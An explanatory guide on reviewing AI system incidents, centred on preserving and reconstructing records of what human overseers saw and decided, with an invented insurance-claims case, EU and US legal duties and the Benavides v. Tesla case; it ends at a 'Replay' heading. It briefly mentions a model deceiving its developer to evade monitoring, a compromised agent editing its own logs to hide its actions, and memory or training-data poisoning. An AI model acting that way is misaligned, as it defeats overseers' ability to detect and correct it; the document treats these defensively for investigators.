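# Reviewing AI system failures: the records needed to reconstruct what people saw and decided

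## What a post-incident review asks about the people overseeing an AI system

A post-incident review is an inquiry by an organisation or public body into what went wrong and why, so that it does not happen again. If an AI system had human overseers, the review examines them as well as what the system received, produced and did. Overseers are the people whose job was to approve, monitor, correct or stop the system, including on-call staff who answer alerts. The investigator has to find out what they saw, noticed and decided, and why.

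Lawmakers and researchers disagree about which events count as incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly have done so a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others in the field. The EU's AI Act also requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers some events in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. For studying oversight, it is more useful to define an incident widely, as an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm or could plausibly have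 done so. An investigator can learn as much about oversight from a case in which an overseer stopped the system just before it caused harm as from a disaster.

### Prevention and blame

Air accident investigation is the clearest model for a review that aims at prevention. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, defines its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. They end with a statement of probable cause and safety recommendations, and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The Board lets companies involved in an accident lend technical staff to the investigation, but bars lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers from that role. Internationally, ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) keeps any proceedings over blame or liability separate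 from the safety investigation.

Reviewers ask different questions from a court or disciplinary panel because their purpose is different. A court or panel compares what a person did with what that person had a duty to do. If a claims handler confirmed a refusal without opening the file, and the procedure required opening it, the panel can make its finding. Reviewers still need to find out how many other handlers confirm refusals without opening the file, how long the file takes to load, and whether the daily quota leaves time to open it. If they stop at "human error", the next handler will face the same loading time and quota.

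So far, AI has little of aviation's separation between investigating incidents and assigning liability. EU rules require providers to investigate after an incident but, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), do not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to adopt the aviation principles, with independent investigators and reporting kept separate from liability. The paper argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A company that reviews its own incident may also employ the overseer and decide whether to discipline them. This gives the overseer a good reason to say little, so records from the time of the incident matter more.

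### Four positions and the traces they leave

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when the risk requires it. The paper treats "overseer" as a role, and one person can hold several such roles. For example, a radiologist may correct a single AI reading and also report a pattern of bad readings to the people who maintain the software. An investigator will find overseers in four positions, each of which leaves different evidence.

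**Approving each action.** The system proposes an action and takes it only if a person agrees. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, calls this by its common name, human-in-the-loop review. The usual record of an approval is a click in an interface or a line in an audit log.

In human-on-the-loop monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Interventions leave a trace, but an hour of watching without intervening leaves almost none, perhaps only a login time. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the lack of interventions alone whether the overseer was watching and satisfied or was not watching.

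**Answering alerts on call.** Automated monitors raise alerts, and a person sorts false alarms from real trouble without watching the system continuously. The records often show when the alert went out, who acknowledged it, what severity they gave it and how they closed it. But these records exist only if an alert fired. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The first record of those cases may be a support ticket or a chat message.

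Some oversight consists of checking samples afterwards. A person reads a selection of finished outputs days or weeks later and records a verdict on each. This is too late to stop the action being checked, so reviewers look at whether earlier samples contained the same fault and whether the checker flagged it.

### Three kinds of record

Any such review uses three kinds of record. The *system log* automatically records what the AI system received, produced and did. The *presentation record* preserves what the overseer's screen or alert displayed when they made the decision. The *decision entry* is the logged line recording who approved, refused, dismissed or escalated something, and when. Presentation records and decision entries are both *oversight records*, which include any record of what an overseer saw, did or gave as a reason.

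An invented case shows how the middle one can be missing without anyone noticing. An insurer uses an AI system to assess claims for water damage, and a human handler must confirm every refusal. The system recommends refusing a £14,200 claim on the ground that the policy had lapsed, and the handler confirms. But the customer had paid two days before the deadline, and the receipt was among eleven documents the system had retrieved.

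The system log and the decision entry are both complete, but the investigator can't learn from them what the handler was looking at. The log contains the eleven documents, the model version, the recommendation and a rather low confidence score. The entry contains the handler's name, the words "refusal confirmed" and the time, 14:32:07. Both records would be identical whether the screen showed the receipt next to the recommendation and the handler missed it, or showed only the line "policy lapsed, refuse", with the documents behind a tab the handler had no reason to open. Opening the claim on a handler's computer today may not help, because the insurer may have redesigned the screen since.

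Ezell and colleagues list eighteen kinds of information that could help explain an incident with an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), from user prompts and reasoning traces to the state of the tools it used. None records what an overseer saw. The closest is the output returned to a user's chat window, which records only what the agent's software sent. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Guarded Commits* that most systems store an approval apart from the workflow it authorises, and that the logs may not preserve the evidence the reviewer looked at. A decision entry is therefore limited evidence by itself.

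### From information to action

An overseer could have prevented the wrong refusal only if the information existed, reached the interface and appeared on the display, and the overseer then noticed it, understood it and acted on it. Any of these six steps could have failed in the claims case, so the review has to reconstruct the sequence and find where it failed.

| Link | How it might have broken | Remedy that fits |
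|---|---|---|
| The information existed | The bank transfer had not yet produced a receipt | A new check or data source |
| It reached the interface | The system retrieved the receipt but passed on only its recommendation | A new alert, or a fuller feed to the screen |
| The interface displayed it | The receipt sat behind an unopened tab | A new screen |
| The overseer noticed it | The receipt was tenth of eleven documents, and the handler had forty seconds | More time, a clearer layout |
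| The overseer understood it | The handler took the payment date for the date of the lapse | Training, clearer labels |
| The overseer acted on it | The handler saw the mistake but had no power to overturn a refusal | More authority, or a quick route to someone who has it |

These remedies are poor substitutes for one another. Training handlers to read receipts doesn't help if the server never sent the receipt, nor does a better screen if the handler isn't allowed to overrule the system. The wrong remedy can also do damage. If the handler missed the receipt among many other notices and the insurer responds by adding an alert, handlers have even more notices to sort through. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same tension in monitoring generally, where greater sensitivity to incidents brings more alerts for people to sort.

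Gaube and colleagues divide the path slightly differently, into five preconditions. Their "information availability" covers roughly the first three links. A review does better to keep those links separate, since the people who collect data, those who route it and those who design screens may work in different teams. Gaube and colleagues also split acting into two parts. The first is whether the overseer was able to intervene, which depends on authority, skill and willingness. The second is whether a workable intervention was available at that moment, given the time and cost it would take. For example, a handler with full authority to reverse a refusal cannot do so if every reversal takes an hour and the quota allows five minutes.

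An older version of this chain, from outside AI, is *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, which doctors have used to study mistakes in anaesthesia. It separates failures to perceive information from failures to comprehend it and failures to project what will happen next. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) had two experts apply this approach to reports from a German incident reporting system. They found such errors in 81.5% of the cases, and in these cases the errors occurred at all three stages: 38.0% at perception, 31.5% at comprehension and 12.0% at projection. The 38.0% doesn't measure inattention alone, because Endsley's perception level includes both "data was not available" and "failure to monitor or observe data". A hospital that attributed all of these errors to inattentive doctors might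 buy training when it needed monitors.

Routine measurements can help a review find where oversight failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch, among other measures. It also says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That seems right as a warning sign, but it does not show the cause. The operator may be inattentive, may never see the evidence, or may lack the power to object. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Its remedies change the job rather than the person doing it, for example by guaranteeing review time and access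 to primary evidence.

An investigator who finds one broken link should still test the later ones. Even after the insurer puts the receipt on the screen, a handler with forty seconds per claim may miss it. Overseers can also look for information themselves, by opening a tab or calling a colleague, so the investigator should ask whether anything on the screen gave the handler reason to look for the hidden receipt.

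Noticing and understanding are the hardest links to document because they happen in someone's head. An overseer's *information state* is what the system had shown them, what they had noticed and what they believed at a given moment. The best written evidence of it is usually a *contemporaneous reason*, one that the overseer wrote down when making the decision. A reason supplied afterwards is weaker, partly because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Investigators have this bias too, because they open the claim file already knowing that the tenth document is the one that matters.

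### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) made a general case that the human part of a decision needs its own records. At the time, much research on accountability focused on explaining models, such as why an algorithm gave a particular score. Cobbe and colleagues argued that problems often begin elsewhere, in the purpose someone chose for the system, the assumptions behind it or the way staff used it. They borrowed from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. They called a process *reviewable* if the people responsible keep the technical and organisational records that someone else would need to assess it, from commissioning the system, through building the model and using it in decisions, to any later investigation.

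Two of their points apply directly to the insurer. Their list of useful records includes what information the system presents to its users, and how. They also insist on recording what actually occurs, since daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. A manual that requires handlers to read every document is not evidence that this handler read the tenth. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps like the insurer's, where information is missing because nobody thought to record it rather than because someone hid it.

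Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that recording everything takes vast storage, threatens the privacy of the people in the files and can leave a reviewer with too much material to work through. They propose selecting records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will have to judge the process. That is sensible, but it leaves the hard choices to each organisation, and research has not yet settled them. After reviewing 122 studies, Chaturvedi and colleagues concluded that the literature still refers to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

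Even a well-chosen record helps only if it still exists when investigators need it and they can trust it. The *retention period* is the time an organisation keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it. If the insurer captured the handler's screen at 14:32 but deletes such captures after thirty days, the capture will be gone by the time a customer complains in the sixth week. A *tamper-evident log* makes records easier to trust because it is built so that investigators can detect later changes to its entries.

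## Listing the records that should exist and securing them

Before reading logs or interviewing anyone, an investigator lists every record that should exist, finds out who holds each one and when they will delete it, and gets the deletion stopped. This comes first because analysis can wait a week, but a screen capture that an insurer deletes after thirty days may be only a day from deletion.

An investigator should base the list on how the system and the job work, because someone who simply collects what the organisation hands over will not learn that something is missing. In *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, a Help Net Security interview about staff who use AI tools without their employer's approval, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says her team has often asked for logs, only for the organisation to reply three days later that it could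 not find them or had never stored them. This is one practitioner's experience, but guarding against the problem takes little effort. Investigators can ask for a few lines of each log from a particular day instead of asking whether the log exists.

### What belongs on the list

For the AI system itself, Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers of agents to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as the filters that screen its answers. These records should include timestamps, location data and anonymised user and session identifiers. Developers should also keep a change log for each new model version. For each tool the agent used, they should record any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use (the contents of a shopping cart, for example).

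Neither company holds all of this information. Users may be the only people who know which accounts they gave the agent access to or how they had set up their browser, so they belong on the list of record holders too.

The human overseer hardly appears in Ezell and colleagues' list. A session identifier can show that somebody was connected, but if the developer has anonymised it, the investigator also needs someone who can link the session to a named handler. It is a little surprising that the overseer gets so little attention, because Ezell and colleagues draw on methods that aviation uses to study human error. One of these, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, includes "unsafe supervision" as one of its four levels of cause. Ezell and colleagues use three groups, which are the system's design, its surroundings and the agent's "cognitive errors". But they set out to explain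 failures of agents and do not present the list as complete.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on compromised AI agents should contain. They distinguish the autonomy that the design allowed from the autonomy the agent exercised during the incident, which can show whether a person had to approve the step that went wrong. They also warn that a raw event, such as a click on part of a page, means little until someone translates it into "clicked the approve button". An investigator who secures the click log therefore also needs the page layout.

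The investigator has to add the rest of the overseer's half. In the insurer's case that would include:

- the version of the claims screen in use that day, its settings, and any trial version that only some handlers had
- web server logs, which may show whether the handler's computer ever requested the receipt
- alerts, acknowledgements, emails and chat messages about the claim
- the rota, the length of the queue and the daily quota
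- the handler's permissions and the written procedure then in force
- earlier complaints or unfinished repair requests about the screen

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls for the named reviewer, what that person had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not accept an organisation chart as a substitute, though organisations sometimes offer one. Most of the listed items describe how oversight was supposed to work, but they are still worth securing because the investigator will later compare them with what the handler did.

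### What the law requires

Legal duties are a second source for the list. If nobody can produce a record the law requires, its absence is itself a finding. But none of the rules below requires an organisation to keep a copy of what an overseer's screen showed.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | What it would show about the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Usually nothing; for remote biometric identification, who verified the result |
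| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Same dates | Nothing about a particular decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep logs for at least six months | Same dates | Only what the log already contains |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report and investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | Nothing, unless the investigation asks |
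| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping store key events | January 2021 | That the car asked the driver to take over, but not what the driver saw |

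The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties probably would not apply to the insurer's water-damage claims, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

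Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, lists purposes that logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. For most systems, it doesn't list the fields that logs must contain. Article 12(3) makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even under this rule, the Act's most specific on logging, the logs would show which two officers confirmed a match but not whether they saw the faces side by side or only read a similarity score.

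*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of system events alone are not enough for compliance where people and AI work together in high-risk settings. It points out that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight rather than from a single bad output. This is a good reason to log more, but the paper's reading of the law is debatable. The Article never mentions the overseer's display, so a company that logs only system events could plausibly argue that it complies.

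Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, interpret, override and stop them. This requirement does not create a record of individual decisions. But providers must also assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation, which an investigator can use to learn what the overseer was *supposed* to see. Providers must keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, far longer than the minimum period for keeping logs of what happened.

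Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, as worded in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers only logs "under their control", and Article 26 limits deployers' duty in the same way. A deployer may therefore have no duty to keep a log that sits on the provider's servers. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack that gradually plants false material in an agent's memory. The period may also run out before a person harmed by a decision learns of it.

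These record-keeping duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An investigator on a European case today therefore cannot assume that anyone had a duty under the Act to keep a log.

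The amendment postponed the logging duties but not the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report within 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. For now, a provider may have to explain an incident that it had no duty to log. The amendment also postponed the rules that define "high-risk", so it is uncertain how far the reporting duty reaches.

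Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring the provider to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This requirement normally binds only the provider, so a deployer that built its own review screen could replace it the day after an incident without breaching the provision.

The European Union has also given its AI Office a power much like a legal hold. The Office supervises, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. During an inspection, its officials can ask staff for explanations and record the answers. Of the powers described here, these come closest to establishing what information an overseer had, but an order to retain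 records cannot recover what a screen showed if nobody captured it.

Under the separate rules for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, a provider that lacks some of the required information at first must record that fact, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Investigators would do well to note missing information in their own lists too.

In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents but set no general rule for keeping logs. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could provide all of this without mentioning that an engineer had dismissed an alert.

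UN Regulation 157 is the most useful model of the group, even though it concerns cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant control and require the driver to take over on request. A *data storage system for automated driving* must log each activation, deactivation and request to take over, with the time and a coded reason, such as the driver being unavailable. The record can show that the car sent a warning and how the driver regained control, by steering, braking or pressing a button. It doesn't show whether the driver looked up or what else was on the dashboard.

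### What disappears first

An old rule in digital forensics is to collect first the evidence that will vanish first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems by ranking nine kinds of evidence. The most fragile is the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. Next is the context window, the full text that the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents. It is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Network traffic and the host computer's memory follow. Logs, the agent's saved memory, and the store of documents from which the system retrieves last longer, though the store changes whenever someone adds or removes a file. Model weights and training data are the most stable.

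All nine concern the machine. A review of oversight has to fit the overseer's evidence into the same queue, which for the insurer might look like this:

| Record | Likely holder | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Open tabs and memory on the handler's computer | The handler | Closing the browser, restarting, or simply carrying on with work |
| Network and firewall logs | The insurer's IT team | Newer entries overwriting older ones |
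| Prompts and outputs | The AI provider, perhaps also the insurer | The provider's deletion schedule |
| Captures of the handler's screen | The insurer | Deletion after thirty days |
| Chat messages about the claim | The chat service, or staff on their own phones | Automatic deletion, a departing employee, tidying up |
| Versions of the model and the claims screen | The AI provider and the insurer's developers | The next update |
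| What the handler remembers | The handler | Time, and every conversation about the case |

The exact order will vary. Help Net Security quotes Wityak as saying that firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be lost first, often before her team arrives. If evidence exists only in a computer's memory, anything the user does next could overwrite it.

Providers' retention periods can also be short. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing by default. A deployer with such an agreement may hold the only copy of what the model received, or there may be no copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when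 agents help with financial decisions or use people's accounts, even if no one has reported an incident.

A handler's recollection begins to change on the first day, when the handler hears how the case turned out and talks to colleagues. It is at the bottom of the table only because the handler may still remember something a year later. The investigator should ask for a short written account straight away, before the handler reads the file. This needs no technical access and can be done while others copy data.

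Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the most fragile evidence within reach first, however valuable the durable evidence might be. That is right for anything someone must copy by hand. But an administrator can often protect several kinds of record together by switching off automatic deletion, which takes a few minutes. It makes sense to do that at once, while a colleague secures the handler's computer, and then copy the remaining records, starting with the most fragile.

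### Placing a legal hold

A *legal hold* is an instruction to stop deleting or altering anything relevant to a dispute or inquiry. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records. An organisation can issue the same instruction, and follow much the same steps, for a review that aims only at prevention.

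1. Define the period and the systems. The period should begin well before the incident, since earlier decisions of the same kind may matter, and run until the organisation has corrected the fault.
2. Find the person who can actually stop the deletion of each record. A department head can promise to keep the screen captures, but an administrator has to change the setting.
3. Suspend automatic deletion, the overwriting of old logs and the routine wiping of laptops when staff leave. Then check that it worked. If the insurer's thirty-day captures are still there on day thirty-one, the change has taken effect.
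4. Write to every holder, including the AI provider, the chat service and any contractors. "All relevant records" is too vague. "Messages in the claims channel from 1 to 20 March, including deleted ones" tells people what to keep. Staff also need to hear that tidying up their own messages would destroy evidence.
5. Remove the AI system's ability to change its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter them to hide what it did.
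6. Copy the records and compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. Log who handled each copy, when and why. This history is the *chain of custody*.
7. Save the versions of the model, the settings, the document store and the overseer's screen before anyone repairs them. If the system is still doing harm, stop it first, then copy, then repair.
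8. Write down what nobody could find, and who looked for it. Review the hold at intervals and end it in writing.

When investigators copy a system's data, they should also compare its clock with a reliable one. Agents often run across several machines, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting on them. If the alert server's clock runs forty seconds behind the claims system's, the handler may seem to have confirmed a refusal after a warning when the warning actually came later.

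A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was complete or accurate at that point. If an administrator edited the decision log on Monday and the investigator hashed it on Tuesday, the hash will match the edited version. Tamper-evident logs, which have to be in place beforehand, are therefore more useful than careful handling afterwards.

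A broad hold also intrudes on privacy, because it preserves customers' bank records and colleagues' private remarks, most of which will turn out to be irrelevant. Data protection law can override the rule in Article 19 of the AI Act on how long to keep logs. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation needs to reconstruct an incident from the smaller part it should disclose in a report. An investigator can apply this distinction to the hold by preserving records widely, letting few people open them and setting a date for reviewing what to delete.

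Organisations may be more reluctant to preserve their own old plans. Wityak says that in almost every incident her team handles, the client explains that the missing improvement was on its roadmap and about to happen. The hold should include those plans. If the insurer's developers had an open request to move receipts out of the hidden tab, the investigator needs to know when they wrote it and why nobody acted on it. Wityak advises companies that fear such a paper trail to write down why they postponed a fix and what protects people in the meantime.

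### Full, partial and outside-only access

A hold works only on records that the person issuing it can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access by what the investigator can obtain, regardless of who employs the investigator.

With full ("white-box") access, an investigator has the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. Partial ("grey-box") access covers the system as deployed, including logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but not the inside of the model. A company that buys in an AI model usually has this level of access. An investigator with outside-only ("black-box") access sees only what goes in and what comes out, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the records to get anything more. These categories are rough, since an investigator may have the logs but not the hidden instructions.

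Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The firm, working from its logs, shows that a suspicious document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches medium confidence. A regulator with only transcripts can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether it came from the model or its inputs. By the time the regulator looks, the provider has updated the model. An invented case can't show that real inquiries would go this way, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a set of real investigations.

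The regulator's difficulty with the update is common, because a provider can change a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. Investigators reviewing oversight need the same kind of link for the overseer's screen, because otherwise they may examine a display that the handler never saw.

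The party with the most access to an AI system may have the least access to evidence about the people overseeing it. The company that made the insurer's model may have every weight and training file but know nothing about what was on the handler's screen. The insurer has only partial access to the model but full access to the screen, the rota and the handler. Investigators should therefore rate their access to the AI system and to its oversight separately. When the same company makes and supervises the model, as in an AI laboratory, it holds both sets of records, and an outsider may be unable to get either.

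### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash shows what can happen when the manufacturer holds the evidence. A Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

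The missing record was a "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data that the car had saved around the time of the crash. The injured man and the dead woman's family wanted it to learn what the car had detected. Tesla said it did not have the data. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a specialist, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer. The recovered data showed that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. Its lawyers told the court that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden the data on purpose.

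In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The verdict concerned liability and did not settle whether Tesla's explanation of the missing file was true. Either way, when a holder says a record doesn't exist, investigators should ask where the device sent its data, what the server received and who searched for the record. They should also copy the device's data before anyone repairs or scraps the device. The recovered snapshot resolved only part of the oversight question, because data on what the car detected does not establish what the driver noticed.

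### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI companies have recently given outsiders closer access. One is Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

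OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These terms settle who may look and who may publish, but they don't require anyone to keep records of what staff saw and decided. Employee-like access might include the chat channels and alert histories that hold such evidence, but many employees can't open an incident file or a colleague's messages. Where access follows an agreed scope, evaluators can count on seeing staff decisions only if the scope includes them. Evaluators who may later have to review an incident would benefit from agreeing in writing beforehand on access to oversight records, the retention period for each kind, and the right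 to ask for a hold. A company with the power to redact could also remove the name of the engineer who closed an alert, or the wording of the alert, if it considers them confidential.

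## Reconstructing what was in front of the overseer

Once the records are safe, the investigator can reconstruct the overseer's view of the case as a timeline of what the screen displayed and what the overseer did. The timeline should run from the moment the case opened until the decision, second by second where the records allow. Anything the overseer learned later, including how the case turned out, belongs in a separate document, or it will get mixed into the description of what they knew when they decided.

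### Working along the chain

It is easiest to start at the source of the information and move towards the overseer. Each link needs its own evidence.

| Link | Records that can establish it | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The information existed | The original source, such as a bank's payment record or a camera's own file | The date on a document may be earlier than the date anyone could have read it |
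| It reached the interface | Delivery receipts, server logs and network logs | A server may log a file as sent although the computer never finished loading it |
| The interface displayed it | A saved screen image or recording, or else the interface version and the user's settings | The same version can look different on a small monitor or with other permissions |
| The overseer noticed it | Clicks, scrolling, access logs, eye tracking, video of the person | People can look straight at something without taking it in |

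Suppose the insurer's logs yield this timeline for the water-damage claim:

- 14:31:27: the server sends the claim page, version 8.3, to the handler's computer
- 14:31:28: the browser requests the claim form and two photographs
- 14:31:41: the handler scrolls to the bottom of the page
- 14:31:55: a chat message from a supervisor appears
- 14:32:07: the handler confirms the refusal

The browser did not request the receipt. If version 8.3 loads a document only when someone opens it, the handler probably did not open this one. If it loads every document in advance, the missing request points to a technical fault, and the handler may have had no receipt to open. The handler may also have looked at the claim that morning, in which case the browser could have used a saved copy without requesting the receipt again. To determine which happened, the investigator needs the logs from earlier in the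 day and a developer who knows how version 8.3 behaved.

Logs of clicks and scrolling are much better at ruling things out than at proving attention. The scroll at 14:31:41 shows that the lower half of the page crossed the screen, not that the handler read it. But in a 2019 review of reading research, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a handler could read about 160 words in forty seconds, so one who spent that long on eleven documents can't have read them all.

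Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention, but it still records only where the eyes pointed. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report the gorilla, though the eye tracker showed that twelve of them had looked directly at it. An investigator can use gaze data to show that an overseer looked at a warning, but to show that the overseer noticed it, they need some sign of a response, such as a question to a colleague, a click on the warning or a written reason that mentions it.

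Access logs from other systems can show that a handler had doubts, even if the claims system doesn't record them. For example, a handler who opened the payments system at 14:31:50 and searched for the customer's name had some doubt about the lapsed policy.

### What surrounds the screen

Two overseers who see identical screens can have very different chances of spotting a mistake, so the investigator also reconstructs the conditions the overseer was working in.

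If the overseer judged a picture, the investigator needs the version the overseer received, after the system compressed it for sending, because the original file on the camera may be much sharper. The investigator should view it at the size it appeared on the overseer's screen.

Delay is harder to establish because people use the word for different things. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel. The age of an image when it appears on the screen can be much greater, for example if the system sends a still picture taken several seconds earlier. Handling time is how long the person then takes to respond.

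Companies that run driverless cars employ remote assistants to respond when a vehicle requests guidance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven of these companies, found typical one-way latencies between about 100 and 300 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to travel from vehicle to assistant and 80 milliseconds to travel back. May Mobility's latency was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, but reached 500 at worst. Typical latency is little use for reviewing a single decision, because a bad connection may have caused the incident. The investigator needs the timestamps on the images the assistant received in those seconds.

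An investigator can work out the queue length even if nobody recorded it. If 212 claims had entered the queue by 14:31 and the handlers had closed 171, then 41 were waiting. The investigator should also list everything the individual overseer had open or had just finished, along with any competing alerts, including those from systems unrelated to the AI. For example, the supervisor's chat message arrived at 14:31:55, twelve seconds before the handler confirmed the refusal, and may have covered part of the page.

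How much time an overseer has depends partly on formal limits and partly on what managers reward. Waymo told the senator in its letter that it measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional wrote that it measures how long they take to connect to a request and resolve it. Neither company gave its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether an assistant who paused to check would have been marked down for it. Shift patterns also matter, because an error in the eleventh hour of a shift raises different questions from one in the first. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote assistants at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, work 12-hour day or night shifts.

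The instructions in force are those that applied on the day, including any changes made by chat message or team briefing. A manual from a month earlier may no longer have been in use.

Finally, the investigator lists the information the overseer could have opened from the main screen. Waymo (2024), for example, described remote assistants having live feeds from the vehicle's exterior cameras, which they could rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car had detected. It helps to record how many actions it took to open each item, how long the item took to load, and any sign on the main screen that it was worth opening. An assistant has little reason to rewind a feed if the live picture looks clear and ordinary.

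### Replay

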